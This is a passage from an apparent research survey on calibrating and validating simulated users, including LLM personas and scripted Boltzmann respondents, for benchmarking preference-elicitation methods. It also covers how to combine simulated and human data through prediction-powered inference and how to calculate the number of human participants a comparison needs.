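| One prompt for the whole group | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| A separate persona for each participant | 0.28 | 95–5 |

To interpret these figures, it helps to separate noise within a respondent from variety between respondents. Suppose everyone chooses between trips A and B. Let p be the overall share choosing A, and let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses it on any one occasion. Then

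p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The left side is the total spread of the answers. The first term on the right is the noise within respondents, and the second is the variety between them. If 70 of 100 travellers always choose A and the other 30 always choose B, all the spread is variety. If each traveller chooses A 70% of the time, all of it is noise. A single survey would show about the same 70–30 split in both cases. But if researchers asked again, the first group would repeat every answer, while the second would repeat only about 58%. Only the first group has individual differences for an elicitation method to find.

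The apparent conflict then disappears. When one prompt produces answers for a whole group, there are no separate respondents whose consistency can be measured. The entropy of 0.93 reflects the model's prediction of how a group would divide. A model can answer very consistently as a single respondent and still overestimate how divided a group is. When each persona answered separately, the total spread was small, so both the noise within personas and the variety between them must have been small.

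Elicitation benchmarks usually question personas one at a time, so the low figure is more relevant to them. If 95% of personas prefer the same design, a method that asks nothing and always predicts the favourite is right 95% of the time. Questions can then improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 28 points for people split 72–28. A benchmark with such uniform personas would therefore show little benefit from even good questions. *PRISM-X* also found less variety among simulated users than among the people they represented.

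More detailed descriptions may not restore the missing variety. In the whole-group simulations, Kuric and colleagues got almost the same results whether or not they described participants' demographics and personalities. An instruction can also have too large an effect. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to feel mild fear, the models never chose to gamble. A persona described as a nervous traveller might refuse every connection, whatever the price, while a real one would still accept some.

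Simulated users may also represent some groups better than others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50% was therefore about right on average for Standard American English speakers but much too high for African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. If an elicitation method also worked less well for speakers of some dialects, a benchmark whose personas all wrote standard English would not detect it.

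### Reasons and ratings

Some elicitation methods learn from people's explanations as well as their choices. In Kuric and colleagues' simulations, the explanations were often generic or made no sense. Some simulated participants praised the visibility of buttons that were the same in every design, and none said they disliked all the options. A method that treated such explanations as accurate could learn preferences unrelated to the choice.

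Benchmarks may also ask a language model to judge the outcome. In the τ-bench experiment with 451 people, GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that the participants had rated. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than theirs by 55% of the rating scale, and it answered more often that it would use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

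The results from the program that checks the database also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and they judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither the program nor the participants are always right, since a participant who overlooked part of her instructions could be happy with the wrong booking. The success rates in both τ-bench studies come from this kind of check, so they don't directly measure whether people were satisfied.

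A judge that can't predict which results a particular person would like is a bigger problem than one that overrates every method equally, since equal overrating doesn't change the methods' order. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, using a system that writes personalised research reports. The system infers a researcher's interests from papers she selects, suggests ways to adapt the report and then writes it. It did well in tests with synthetic users and language-model judges.

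Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 people as they used the system. The participants liked 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the system described someone's interests too broadly based on a few papers, or suggested changes that would make a report too narrow.

The researchers then asked four language models to predict whether a participant had liked a particular output. They defined the relevant kind of error and provided six examples, but none of the models did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which was right two-thirds of the time because the test included two liked outputs for each disliked one.

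A judge that fails this demanding standard could still be useful. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the outputs a person disliked and 35% of those the person liked. It would be right 63% of the time, less often than the constant guess. But the person would have disliked 46% of the outputs it flagged, compared with 33% of all outputs, so the judge could help a developer find outputs to check with people. It would still be a poor source of right answers for a benchmark, because the person would have liked more than half of the outputs it flagged.

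## Calibrating simulated users against recorded human answers

Calibration means adjusting a simulated user until its answers match recorded human answers by a stated measure. In the traveller example, a researcher might start with the recorded choices of 200 people who each picked one trip from each of 20 pairs. She would then change a scripted respondent's β, or a persona's prompt, until the simulated choices resemble the recorded ones.

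The researcher first chooses the human record and decides what has to match. She then fits the simulated user and tests it on people and questions that played no part in the fit. The choice of record limits what she can match, because each kind of match needs particular data:

| What has to match | What the record must contain | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Both options of every pair and the one chosen | Probability of the recorded choices |
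| Errors | Some questions asked twice, at several levels of difficulty | Share of repeated answers at each level |
| Ties and refusals | A way to state no preference or skip | Share of ties and skips |
| Wording | Replies in people's own words | Length, vocabulary, amount revealed per message |
| Stopping | Sessions that people could leave when they liked | Share who leave after each question |

A log of past bookings covers only the traveller's choices, and often covers them incompletely, since it may not show which trips the traveller turned down.

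If the simulated travellers predict how held-out people answer the original questions, the fit holds for the population the recorded answers came from. If they also predict answers to held-out questions, that is some evidence for the response model itself. When a persona represents a particular person, some of her answers have to go into the profile and others have to be kept to test it.

### Fitting β

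Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose that a researcher knows the gap in value between the two trips and has n answers at that gap, of which k are correct. If P is the Boltzmann probability of choosing the better trip, the logarithm of the likelihood is

k × ln P + (n − k) × ln(1 − P).

This is highest when P equals k / n, which gives

β = ln(k / (n − k)) / gap.

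If people pick the better trip in 75 of 100 answers at a gap of 1 euro, β is ln 3, or about 1.10 per euro, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 1.55. With several sizes of gap, β has no simple formula, but a computer can easily find the best-fitting value.

The researcher doesn't know the gaps, because they depend on each person's w. She has to estimate w and β together, and using a single w for everyone can badly distort β. Suppose half of the travellers value an hour at 20 euros, half value it at 32, and nobody makes mistakes. Each of them considers four trips that save one hour and cost 16, 22, 30 or 36 euros more. Everyone takes the first trip, only those who value an hour at 32 euros take the second and third, and nobody takes the last. The best fit with one w and one β is w = 26 and β = 0.23 per euro. A scripted traveller with these settings would make the wrong choice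 28% of the time at a gap of 4 euros.

Fitting a single w to everyone's answers treats differences between people as noise in each person's answers, leaving an elicitation method no individual preferences to find. Estimating a separate w for each person avoids this, but requires enough answers from everyone.

### Answers at one level of difficulty

A constant slip rate of 25% fits the 75 correct answers out of 100 exactly as well as β = ln 3. The two models disagree only at other gaps:

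| Gap in value | Correct answers, Boltzmann with β = ln 3 | Correct answers, constant 25% slip |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 75% | 75% |
| €3 | 96.4% | 75% |
| €10 | 99.998% | 75% |

A million more answers at 1 euro would make the estimate of β very precise but wouldn't make the Boltzmann rule more credible. Holding out some of those answers as a test wouldn't help, because both models predict them equally well. Testing the rule requires held-out questions that differ in difficulty from the ones used in the fit.

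The first question in the halving procedure has a gap of 28 euros. The fitted Boltzmann traveller almost never answers it wrongly, while the traveller with the constant slip rate does so in a quarter of runs.

Twenty answers at 3 euros would usually be enough to choose between the models. If 19 are correct, the result is 17 times as probable under the Boltzmann rule as under the constant slip rate. If 15 are correct, it is nearly 390 times as probable under the constant slip rate.

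People may also combine the two patterns, making more errors on close calls and occasionally pressing the wrong button. If they were right 75% of the time at a gap of 1 euro and 90% at 3 euros, a Boltzmann rule with β = 1.41 and 8.8% of answers reversed would fit perfectly. But this model has two parameters fitted to two percentages, so the perfect fit is no evidence for it. The model also predicts that people would never be right more than 91.2% of the time, however easy the question, and answers at a gap of 10 euros could test that.

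### Decision makers trained on a formula

A neural network could learn a response model that nobody has written down if it were trained on human answers. *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) trains networks to replace the decision maker in optimisation with several conflicting objectives, but its training data contain no human answers.

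The method starts with a chosen target solution. A formula then compares each candidate solution with the target and gives every objective one of four labels: improve it, improve it up to a given level, leave it, or let it get worse up to a given limit. One network learns to predict the labels and another learns the levels and limits, which include a random error meant to imitate human imprecision. On test data from eight problems, the first network predicted the label correctly 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the objective. This accuracy measures how well the network copies the formula, so the simulated user is still scripted.

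Yadav and Deb also built a version that draws its labels at random from predicted probabilities, because the deterministic version always gave the same solution the same label. On one problem, where the best solutions form separate groups, the optimisation procedure reached the edge of a group, received the same label again and got stuck. With random labels and gradually loosened limits, it crossed the gap and came close to the target.

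Some randomness is reasonable, since a person might well judge the same solution differently on a second look. But the test was whether the procedure reached its target, and adjusting a simulated user on that basis may make the procedure's task easier without making the simulated user more like a person. The training did not tie the amount of randomness to how often people change their minds.

In *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, also from 2026, Yadav and Deb propose using such networks to compare four interactive procedures. Each problem and each target needs its own pair of networks. A researcher could calibrate the networks by replacing the formula's labels with people's, but few people would label enough solutions. Yadav and Deb generate their training solutions from populations of 1,000 to 2,000 candidates.

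### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

A persona has no β to adjust, so designers fit it by putting material from real people into the prompt, fine-tuning a model on transcripts, or having a model extract rules of behaviour from logs.

*ConvApparel* compares two of these approaches against a plain prompt. Google researchers recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes with an automated assistant. Participants shopped as if for themselves and afterwards rated how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

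The researchers then built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. The first had only general instructions, such as to keep its messages short and to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received, at every turn, the three recorded conversations most similar to its own. They fine-tuned the third to predict the participants' next messages.

The simulated shoppers with access to human data came closer to people on most measures, including message length and acceptance of recommendations. Statistical tests still found differences between them and people, but none between separate groups of human participants. A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations was right 99% of the time. A much simpler one that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so most simulated shoppers could be identified by vocabulary alone. This difference in vocabulary is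 a problem for an elicitation method that interprets free text, but may not matter for one that asks only for a choice between A and B.

Matching messages is also weak evidence of what a simulated shopper wants. The participants had their own preferences, and the record contains only what they happened to mention. A fine-tuned simulated traveller could complain about layovers as often as real travellers do without placing a stable value on an hour of travel time.

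### Customer twins built from reviews

Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, try to recover the preferences of particular people. They find Reddit users who are active in forums about a product and collect everything these users have written on the site. When a user's "customer digital twin" chooses between two products, a search retrieves the user's most relevant past comments and a language model makes the choice. A logistic regression converts the choices into a value for each product feature, as in ordinary conjoint analysis.

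Xuan and colleagues report that the twins predict real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy, and that a study of computer monitors produced preferences "consistent with market realities". The accuracy figure is more relevant to elicitation, because twins that all expressed the same popular opinions could also reproduce the market's preferences. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing the most popular option would be right, and how often the users would give the same answers if asked again.

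Reviews are also an incomplete record of trade-offs. A traveller who writes "never again with two layovers" reveals that she dislikes connections, but not how much she would pay to avoid one. Xuan and colleagues collect comments from all over Reddit partly so that the model can use clues such as occupation and lifestyle when a user has never discussed a feature. The twin's answer may then come from what the model associates with that kind of person.

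### Behaviour profiles from logs

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) extracts 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each user, GPT-4o writes up to 15 commands about how the person communicates, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, and adds examples from the person's own messages. Commands alone can make the simulated user exaggerate these habits, so the examples show how far to take each one.

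In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o replayed 600 recorded conversations with and without the original user's profile. A judge, also GPT-4o, compared each replay with the original on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. On technical knowledge, about 93% matched with or without a profile. The average for the other four aspects, which concern tone, writing style, the sharing of information and pacing, rose from 7% to 33%, so two thirds of those comparisons still failed by this judge's standard.

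The test was also not fully held out. Zhu, Tan and colleagues removed examples from the conversation under test, but they kept the commands. In 530 of the 600 cases, GPT-4o had been given the test conversation when it wrote those commands. In 150 of these, it was the user's only conversation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from commands that describe the same conversation that is replayed in the test.

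The profiles describe how people write but not what they want. A profile could make a simulated traveller type in lower case and answer in four words, but her w would still have to come from the designer or from the language model's own assumptions. The profiles could improve the response model of a benchmark that already has a source of true rewards.

### Resemblance and results

Zhu, Tan and colleagues also gave random profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. They call this a realistic stress test, but the comparison included no people, so it can't show whether the lower rates are closer to what the agent would achieve with real customers.

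Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, made the missing comparison with 483 recorded conversations between people and an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. The simulators they tested include their own, CUE, which converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers, translates these into commands for a language model, and adds examples from similar conversations. Another, PPol, repeatedly revises a program that writes personas until the personas score well on realism.

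The table shows how easily a language-model judge could tell each simulated customer from a person, and how far the agent's success rate with that simulated customer was from its rate with people, in percentage points. Lower is better in every column.

| Simulated customer | Told from people, GPT-5.4 Mini | Error in success rate, GPT-5.4 Mini | Told from people, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Error in success rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
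|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 0.44 | 9 | 0.38 | 21 |
| PPol | 0.09 | 22 | 0.17 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 | 0.32 | 32 |
| CUE | 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 12 |

With both language models, PPol and RealUserSim made the simulated customer more humanlike but the success rate less accurate. CUE avoided this problem with those two models, but with a third, Llama 3.1 8B, task instructions alone gave a smaller error than any persona. Two simulators fine-tuned on transcripts, UserLM-8b and the one in *Know You First and Be You Better*, also had larger errors than Llama with task instructions alone. Their errors were 39 and 47 points when they played customers in general rather than particular participants, while Llama's was 21.

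A persona can change how hard the task is as well as how the customer sounds. In one of Zhu, Tan and colleagues' examples, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" instead of naming two of them, and the agent cancelled four. A terse real customer might still have named the right reservations.

Writing tasks showed a similar split. With GPT-5.4 Mini, CUE and RealUserSim matched people about equally well on conversation quality, with average errors of 1.33 and 1.39 on a ten-point scale. CUE was much closer on the quality of the finished document, with an error of 2.21 compared with 5.80 for RealUserSim.

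These results support Kantharuban and Mueller's advice to check outcomes directly instead of trusting realism scores, but they are weaker evidence that CUE is the best simulator. CUE could use examples from other conversations, while RealUserSim ran without any in this test. The comparison also used only one agent, so it can't show whether any of the simulators would rank several agents correctly. Each simulated customer replayed the conversation its profile came from, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict the same person's next conversation.

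The table also shows that a calibration is specific to one language model. RealUserSim's error was 11 points with GPT-5.4 Mini and 32 with Gemini. Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt may not carry over because models can respond to the same instruction differently. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was really upset.

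Calibrated simulators can also produce believable users without covering the whole population. In casual conversations from an earlier study, 81% of CUE's simulated users had a close match in writing style among the real users, more than for any other simulator. But only 69% of the real users had a close match among CUE's simulated users, compared with 78% for UserLM-8b and 80% for Wang, Li and colleagues' simulator. An elicitation benchmark with such gaps could leave out the people a method serves badly.

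### Questions that the record does not contain

The main objection to calibration is that a new elicitation method uses questions that are not in the record. A simulated traveller that fits every recorded answer may still answer these new questions wrongly. Balog and Zhai point out that logs reflect only the version of the system in use at the time.

Active query selection makes this problem worse. A method that assumes a fitted Boltzmann rule may choose queries with larger gaps between the options than any in the recorded human answers, as with the trips that save ten hours. Its benchmark score then depends mostly on the part of the response model for which there are no data.

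One way to avoid the problem is to use only recorded data. *Beyond States* (2026) simulates search engine users and takes every query from the original logs, because invented queries would introduce biases that are "difficult to quantify". As a result, simulated sessions can't contain more queries than the real ones and are shorter on average. This restriction is sensible for studying which results people click on, but it would rule out most tests of a new elicitation method, since the main purpose of such a method is to choose which questions to ask.

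Researchers can make a record of human answers more useful for future elicitation methods by asking each person questions drawn at random from a wide range. Records from adaptive methods are less suitable because those methods move towards each person's break-even point and so collect mostly close calls. Random questions include both easy and hard choices, which lets researchers distinguish a Boltzmann traveller, who slips more often on close calls, from one with a constant slip rate.

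Recorded answers to randomly chosen questions also allow a limited test without any response model. Suppose 1,000 people each answered questions drawn at random from a set of 20. About 50 of them started with the question the new method would have asked first, and their answers show directly how people respond to it. But only two or three of those 50 then received the question the method would have asked next, so testing longer sessions still requires a fitted simulator. Answers about random pairs of trips also can't show how people would answer an open question such as "What matters to you when you travel?"

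**Counterfactual tests.** To imitate the arrival of a new method, a researcher can fit the simulated user to one part of the record and test it on another part collected under different conditions. *ConvApparel*, which was designed for this, randomly assigned 80% of its shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately poor one that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a degraded catalogue. Participants' average frustration rating was higher with the poor assistant (0.16 versus 0.06), and their average satisfaction rating was lower (0.23 versus 0.38).

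The researchers then fitted simulated shoppers only to conversations with the helpful assistant and had them talk to the poor one. Both the fine-tuned shopper and the one given similar conversations became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The shopper with only a prompt mostly stayed polite and patient. The shopper given similar conversations also adapted when the researchers fitted it to conversations with the poor assistant and had it talk to the helpful one.

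This is good evidence that the fitted shoppers had learned more than how people react to one assistant. But some human shoppers had been frustrated with the helpful assistant too, so the simulated shoppers had examples of frustration to draw on. A language model also judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. When the researchers checked this model's judgments against participants' own ratings, the correlation was only about 0.17, and the model exaggerated the difference between the assistants. Human observers who read the transcripts did no better at guessing how participants had felt.

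The test also covered only one kind of poor assistant. A closer equivalent for elicitation would be to record people using several methods, fit the simulated user to all but one, and predict the results of the method left out. Accurate predictions would support using the simulator for new methods that differ from the ones used for fitting about as much as that method did. A simulator that predicts the results of a method offering new pairs of trips may still fail when a method asks for prices, because people can reveal different values in the two formats.

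The most direct check is to ask new people the new method's questions. Suppose 90% of simulated travellers accept a particular trip, but only 80% of real travellers would. Asking 100 people would reveal the difference about four times out of five. A check of this size can detect large errors on a few important questions, but not small errors on every question.

With an adaptive method, some of these people have to go through whole sessions. The simulated travellers' early answers determine the later questions, so a list of questions taken from simulated sessions may omit questions that real people would reach. Whole sessions also show whether people understand the questions and when they give up.

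If the check fails, the researcher can add the new answers to the record and refit the simulated user. She then needs different people for the next check, because the simulator has been fitted to the first group's answers. She can also leave the simulator unchanged and use the human answers to correct its estimates. Either way, the check covers only the questions the method asked at the time, so a later version that asks different questions needs a new check.

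## Study designs that combine simulated and human respondents

Researchers can use simulated and human respondents one after the other, or combine both kinds of answers in one estimate. In a staged design, they develop elicitation methods in simulation and then test them on people. The human test can check the simulated ranking only if it also includes the methods that ranked lower in simulation.

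Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "simulate-then-validate" and treat the simulated stage as exploratory. They review a result that supports this caution: across 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A method that clearly outperforms another in simulation may therefore have no advantage with people.

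Two recent projects had very different stages with human respondents: the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, and a test of Active-MoSH, the method introduced in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*.

| Human stage | Who took part | Elicitation methods people used | Could it reverse the simulated order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-transplant study | 26 finished, 22 quit | One | No |
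| Active-MoSH, choosing images | 21 crowd workers | Four | Yes, if the differences were large |
| Active-MoSH, planning treatment | One expert, three past patients | Four | Only for this expert |

### One method tried on people

Zilberstein and colleagues compared six algorithms and tuned their own in simulation, then tested only their own with people. The study therefore could not show whether the algorithm based on binary search would have worked better with people.

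Participants who finished answered about 40 questions on average, which the researchers say is similar to the number in the simulations. This is weak evidence that people answer as the simulated respondents did, because the algorithm stops once the answers have narrowed the possible weights far enough, whether or not those answers were right. The halving procedure likewise asks careful and careless travellers the same number of questions.

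The ten extra questions at the end are more informative. The fitted utility function agreed exactly with 75.8% of the answers. One of the tuned settings allows for answers that are off by up to 0.01 in utility, but 22.5% of these answers differed from the fitted function by more than that. Errors in the fitted weights may explain some of the mismatch, but the allowance was probably too small for people.

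The people who quit did so after 8.3 questions on average. Simulated respondents never quit, so the first stage did not show that nearly half of the human participants would. The researchers left those who quit out of the analysis, and the people who remained may have been more patient or more careful than most.

The human stage did test one modelling choice, by comparing the fitted formula with language models that also read participants' explanations of their answers. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their answers, the formula predicted 107 of 130 answers correctly and the best language model predicted 103. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the formula is better.

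### Four methods tried on people

Active-MoSH shows users a few solutions, and they respond by moving a target or a strict limit. For example, a traveller might set a target price of 150 euros and a strict limit of 200. With the alternatives, users choose between two solutions, rank all the solutions or rank only some.

Active-MoSH often did best in simulations of four problems, with ten trials on each. But the researchers wrote different answering rules for different methods. For methods that asked for choices or rankings, the scripted respondent only compared noisy utilities. For Active-MoSH, the script used the ideal solution and, when that solution lay outside the limits, moved the worst-placed limit towards it. The advantage could therefore have come from the method or from unusually helpful scripted answers. The researchers acknowledge that real people would adjust limits more flexibly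 than their rules do.

In the image study, participants picked magazine covers to match an assigned balance of realism and vivid colour. After two rounds, Active-MoSH scored significantly higher than pairwise choice and full ranking (adjusted p = 0.05 for each), but not significantly higher than partial ranking (p = 0.07). These tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for Active-MoSH. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled the p-values, and none of the differences would have been significant.

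Comparing methods by number of rounds also favours those with slower rounds. Participants took 9.7 seconds on average to move a limit and 2.8 to choose between two images, so they could answer about seven pairwise questions in the time of two adjustments. The researchers used these timings to rerun two problems in the simulation, counting an adjustment as three pairwise choices instead of two. The full version of Active-MoSH still scored highest on both, but on one its lead over pairwise choice was only 0.99 to 0.97. Participants also rated it the most mentally demanding method, which the simulation could not have measured.

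In the clinical case, an expert planned radiation treatment for past patients within 30 minutes. The plans scored 1.11 with Active-MoSH and 0.80 to 0.82 with the other methods, where 1 matches the plan clinicians had approved. The gap is large, and the test could have favored another method. But the study had only one expert, so we can't tell how much the result varies between clinicians, and the score weighted six treatment goals equally instead of by the expert's own preferences.

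Human results test a simulation more strictly when researchers commit to its predictions beforehand. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes this procedure for surveys. The researchers based 1,271 simulated respondents on people who had answered a survey in 2025, used them to predict the answers to new questions, and registered the predictions before any human answers arrived. They then compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 people. Developers of elicitation methods could likewise register the predicted order of the methods and the gaps between them before collecting human results.

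### Correcting a simulated comparison

The statistical design leaves the simulator unchanged and uses human answers to correct the estimate. It relies on prediction-powered inference, which combines a few real measurements with many predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count.

Suppose that n people each use methods A and B. Call a person's score with A minus her score with B her gap, Y. A simulated twin of each person also uses both methods, and its gap is f. Another N twins represent people who don't take part. The corrected estimate of the average gap is

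average Y + λ × (average f of the N extra twins − average f of the n paired twins).

Suppose A leads by 2 points among 100 people, by 6 among their twins and by 5 among 10,000 extra twins. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2 + (5 − 6) = 1 point. The simulated leads affect the estimate only through the difference between them. The twins of these 100 people favoured A by a point more than twins in general, which suggests that the 100 people also favoured A more than most people would.

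If the paired and extra twins represent the same population, their averages differ only by chance, so the correction is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong about A's lead.

To find the variance, separate the two independent parts of the estimate. The n people and their twins contribute the average of Y − λf, and the extra twins contribute λ times the average of f. With standard deviations σ_Y and σ_f, and a correlation ρ between a person's gap and her twin's,

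variance = (σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f) / n + λ²σ_f² / N.

If both standard deviations equal σ and N is very large, this becomes

variance = σ² × (1 + λ² − 2λρ) / n.

The simple correction uses λ = 1, which gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n. The variance is lowest at λ = ρ, where it is σ²(1 − ρ²) / n. With human respondents alone, it is σ² / n. With n people, the simple correction is therefore as precise as a human-only study of n / (2(1 − ρ)) people, and the tuned correction is as precise as one of n / (1 − ρ²) people.

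| Correlation between person and twin | 100 people are worth, simple correction | 100 people are worth, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, the simple correction makes the estimate less precise, because the twins' unrelated variation adds more noise than the correction removes from the human responses. The number of extra twins also matters, and with 1,000 of them, the 278 in the table falls to 239.

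In tests by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the tuned correction was essentially never worse than using the real measurements alone. The guarantee behind it holds only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate λ from the data. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) points out that this estimate of λ is noisy when there are few human labels. By a rough calculation, with 20 people and a correlation of 0.2, the noise would slightly outweigh the gain from the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected estimate is exactly unbiased when λ doesn't depend on the human answers it corrects, so researchers could choose λ in a pilot study.

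### What the correction requires

The correction helps only if the simulator matches individuals, although a simulator can rank methods correctly without matching them. If each simulated traveller had someone else's w, the average gap between A and B would still be right, but the correlation between people and their twins would be about zero, so the correction would make the estimate from 100 people no more precise.

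Current twins may not be much better. In *PRISM-X*, twins that held their own conversations ranked 56% of pairs of assistants in the same order as the person did. If the gaps between paired assistants are normally distributed around zero, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, so adding the twins would give a study of 100 people the precision of 104. Twins that read the person's own conversations agreed on 61% of pairs, which under the same assumption corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 and the precision of 113 people. Hullman and colleagues also warn that gains may be modest when behaviour varies a lot.

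*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that when each person answers many questions, researchers have to calculate the correlation between simulated and human results across people rather than across individual answers. For example, a simulator may match many answers because almost everyone would pay 5 euros to save two hours, but those matches don't help to predict which travellers do better with one elicitation method than with another.

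The extra twins must also come from the same population as the participants. If a designer invents the extra personas and makes too many of them hurried, the two simulated averages differ for reasons other than chance, and the correction adds bias. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) also requires that the predictions be made without the answers used to correct them. A simulator fitted to the same 100 people would be more accurate for them than for anyone else.

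Most importantly, the correction needs human data on every method in the comparison. In Kim and colleagues' locomotion tasks, human labels lowered the average scores of two reward models but raised Preference Transformer's. A correction based on the first two would have moved the third score in the wrong direction. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues that the same applies to tasks, because a model that matches people on some tasks may not match them on related ones. If the methods are adaptive, people have to complete whole sessions with each one, though the correction can reduce the number of people needed for each method.

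Social scientists have begun to use such corrections with simulated respondents. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat people as the gold standard and language models' answers as potentially informative observations. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) considers the correction alongside prompting and fine-tuning. van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, use predictions as extra measurements within randomised experiments. None of these projects compares elicitation methods, but van Loon and Kanopka's design is the closest to such a comparison because researchers could assign people to methods at random.

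### Simulators that the developer has not seen

A cheaper check for overfitting is to test the method on a response model that its developer did not choose. The developer freezes the settings and gives the program to an independent organiser, who runs it on simulated respondents that the developer cannot see and returns only the scores. The organiser also has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who sees many scores can fit the hidden model by trial and error.

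In the five-question example, a developer who knew only the Boltzmann traveller would use two extra questions to repeat the 4-euro question. If the hidden traveller made mistakes on 10% of all questions, the test would show that repeating the 16-euro question works better.

A method that uses a new kind of answer needs its own rules for how simulated users respond. To include Active-MoSH, for example, the organiser would have to decide how a simulated user moves a limit. One person should write these rules for every method and base them on the same true reward, so that no method gets a more helpful respondent than the others.

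A hidden formula may still share unrealistic assumptions with the developer's own, such as that users read every price and duration correctly. Researchers can therefore add a second family of simulators, such as language models trained on real users' messages. They should compare the gap between methods rather than individual scores, since a harder respondent can lower every score. A somewhat smaller gap doesn't prove overfitting, because noisier held-out choices also shrink real differences. If a method's lead disappears or reverses at a similar noise level, the method probably depended on something specific to the first simulator.

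A lead that holds in both tests could still come from a flaw that all the simulators share. Only a large enough human comparison can detect such a flaw. One of Suh and colleagues' assistants also improved with an unseen simulated user, but people showed no measurable preference for it.

### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose a developer claims that method A predicts 5 percentage points more held-out choices than B. In the heart-transplant study, where each person answered ten held-out questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.3 points between participants. If accuracy varies as much with A and B, and each person uses only one of them, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires

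people per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.3² / 5² ≈ 167.

This agrees with *Mind the Style* (2026), which gives a figure of 170 to 180 people per group for detecting a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Many studies are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at leading conferences such as CHI, which covers human-computer interaction. With ten people per method, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

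Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in several ways. With only ten questions per person, chance alone would produce about two thirds of the variance in the heart study's accuracy figures. With 40 held-out questions, about 85 people per method would be enough, if they didn't tire. If each person instead used both methods and answered ten questions after each, about 110 people in total might be enough, with half starting with A and half with B. This assumes that some people are easier to predict than others whichever method they use, and that the first method doesn't affect the results of the second. Simulated twins with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the original 167 people per method to about 152.

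These numbers include only people who finish. At the heart study's completion rate, researchers would have to recruit about 310 people per method for 167 to finish. If one method drove more people away, comparing only those who finished could favour it, because its remaining users might be unusually careful. Zilberstein and colleagues asked their held-out questions at the end, so they had no answers from people who quit. Asking some of these questions at the start would let researchers score a method's latest estimate for everyone, including those who leave early.
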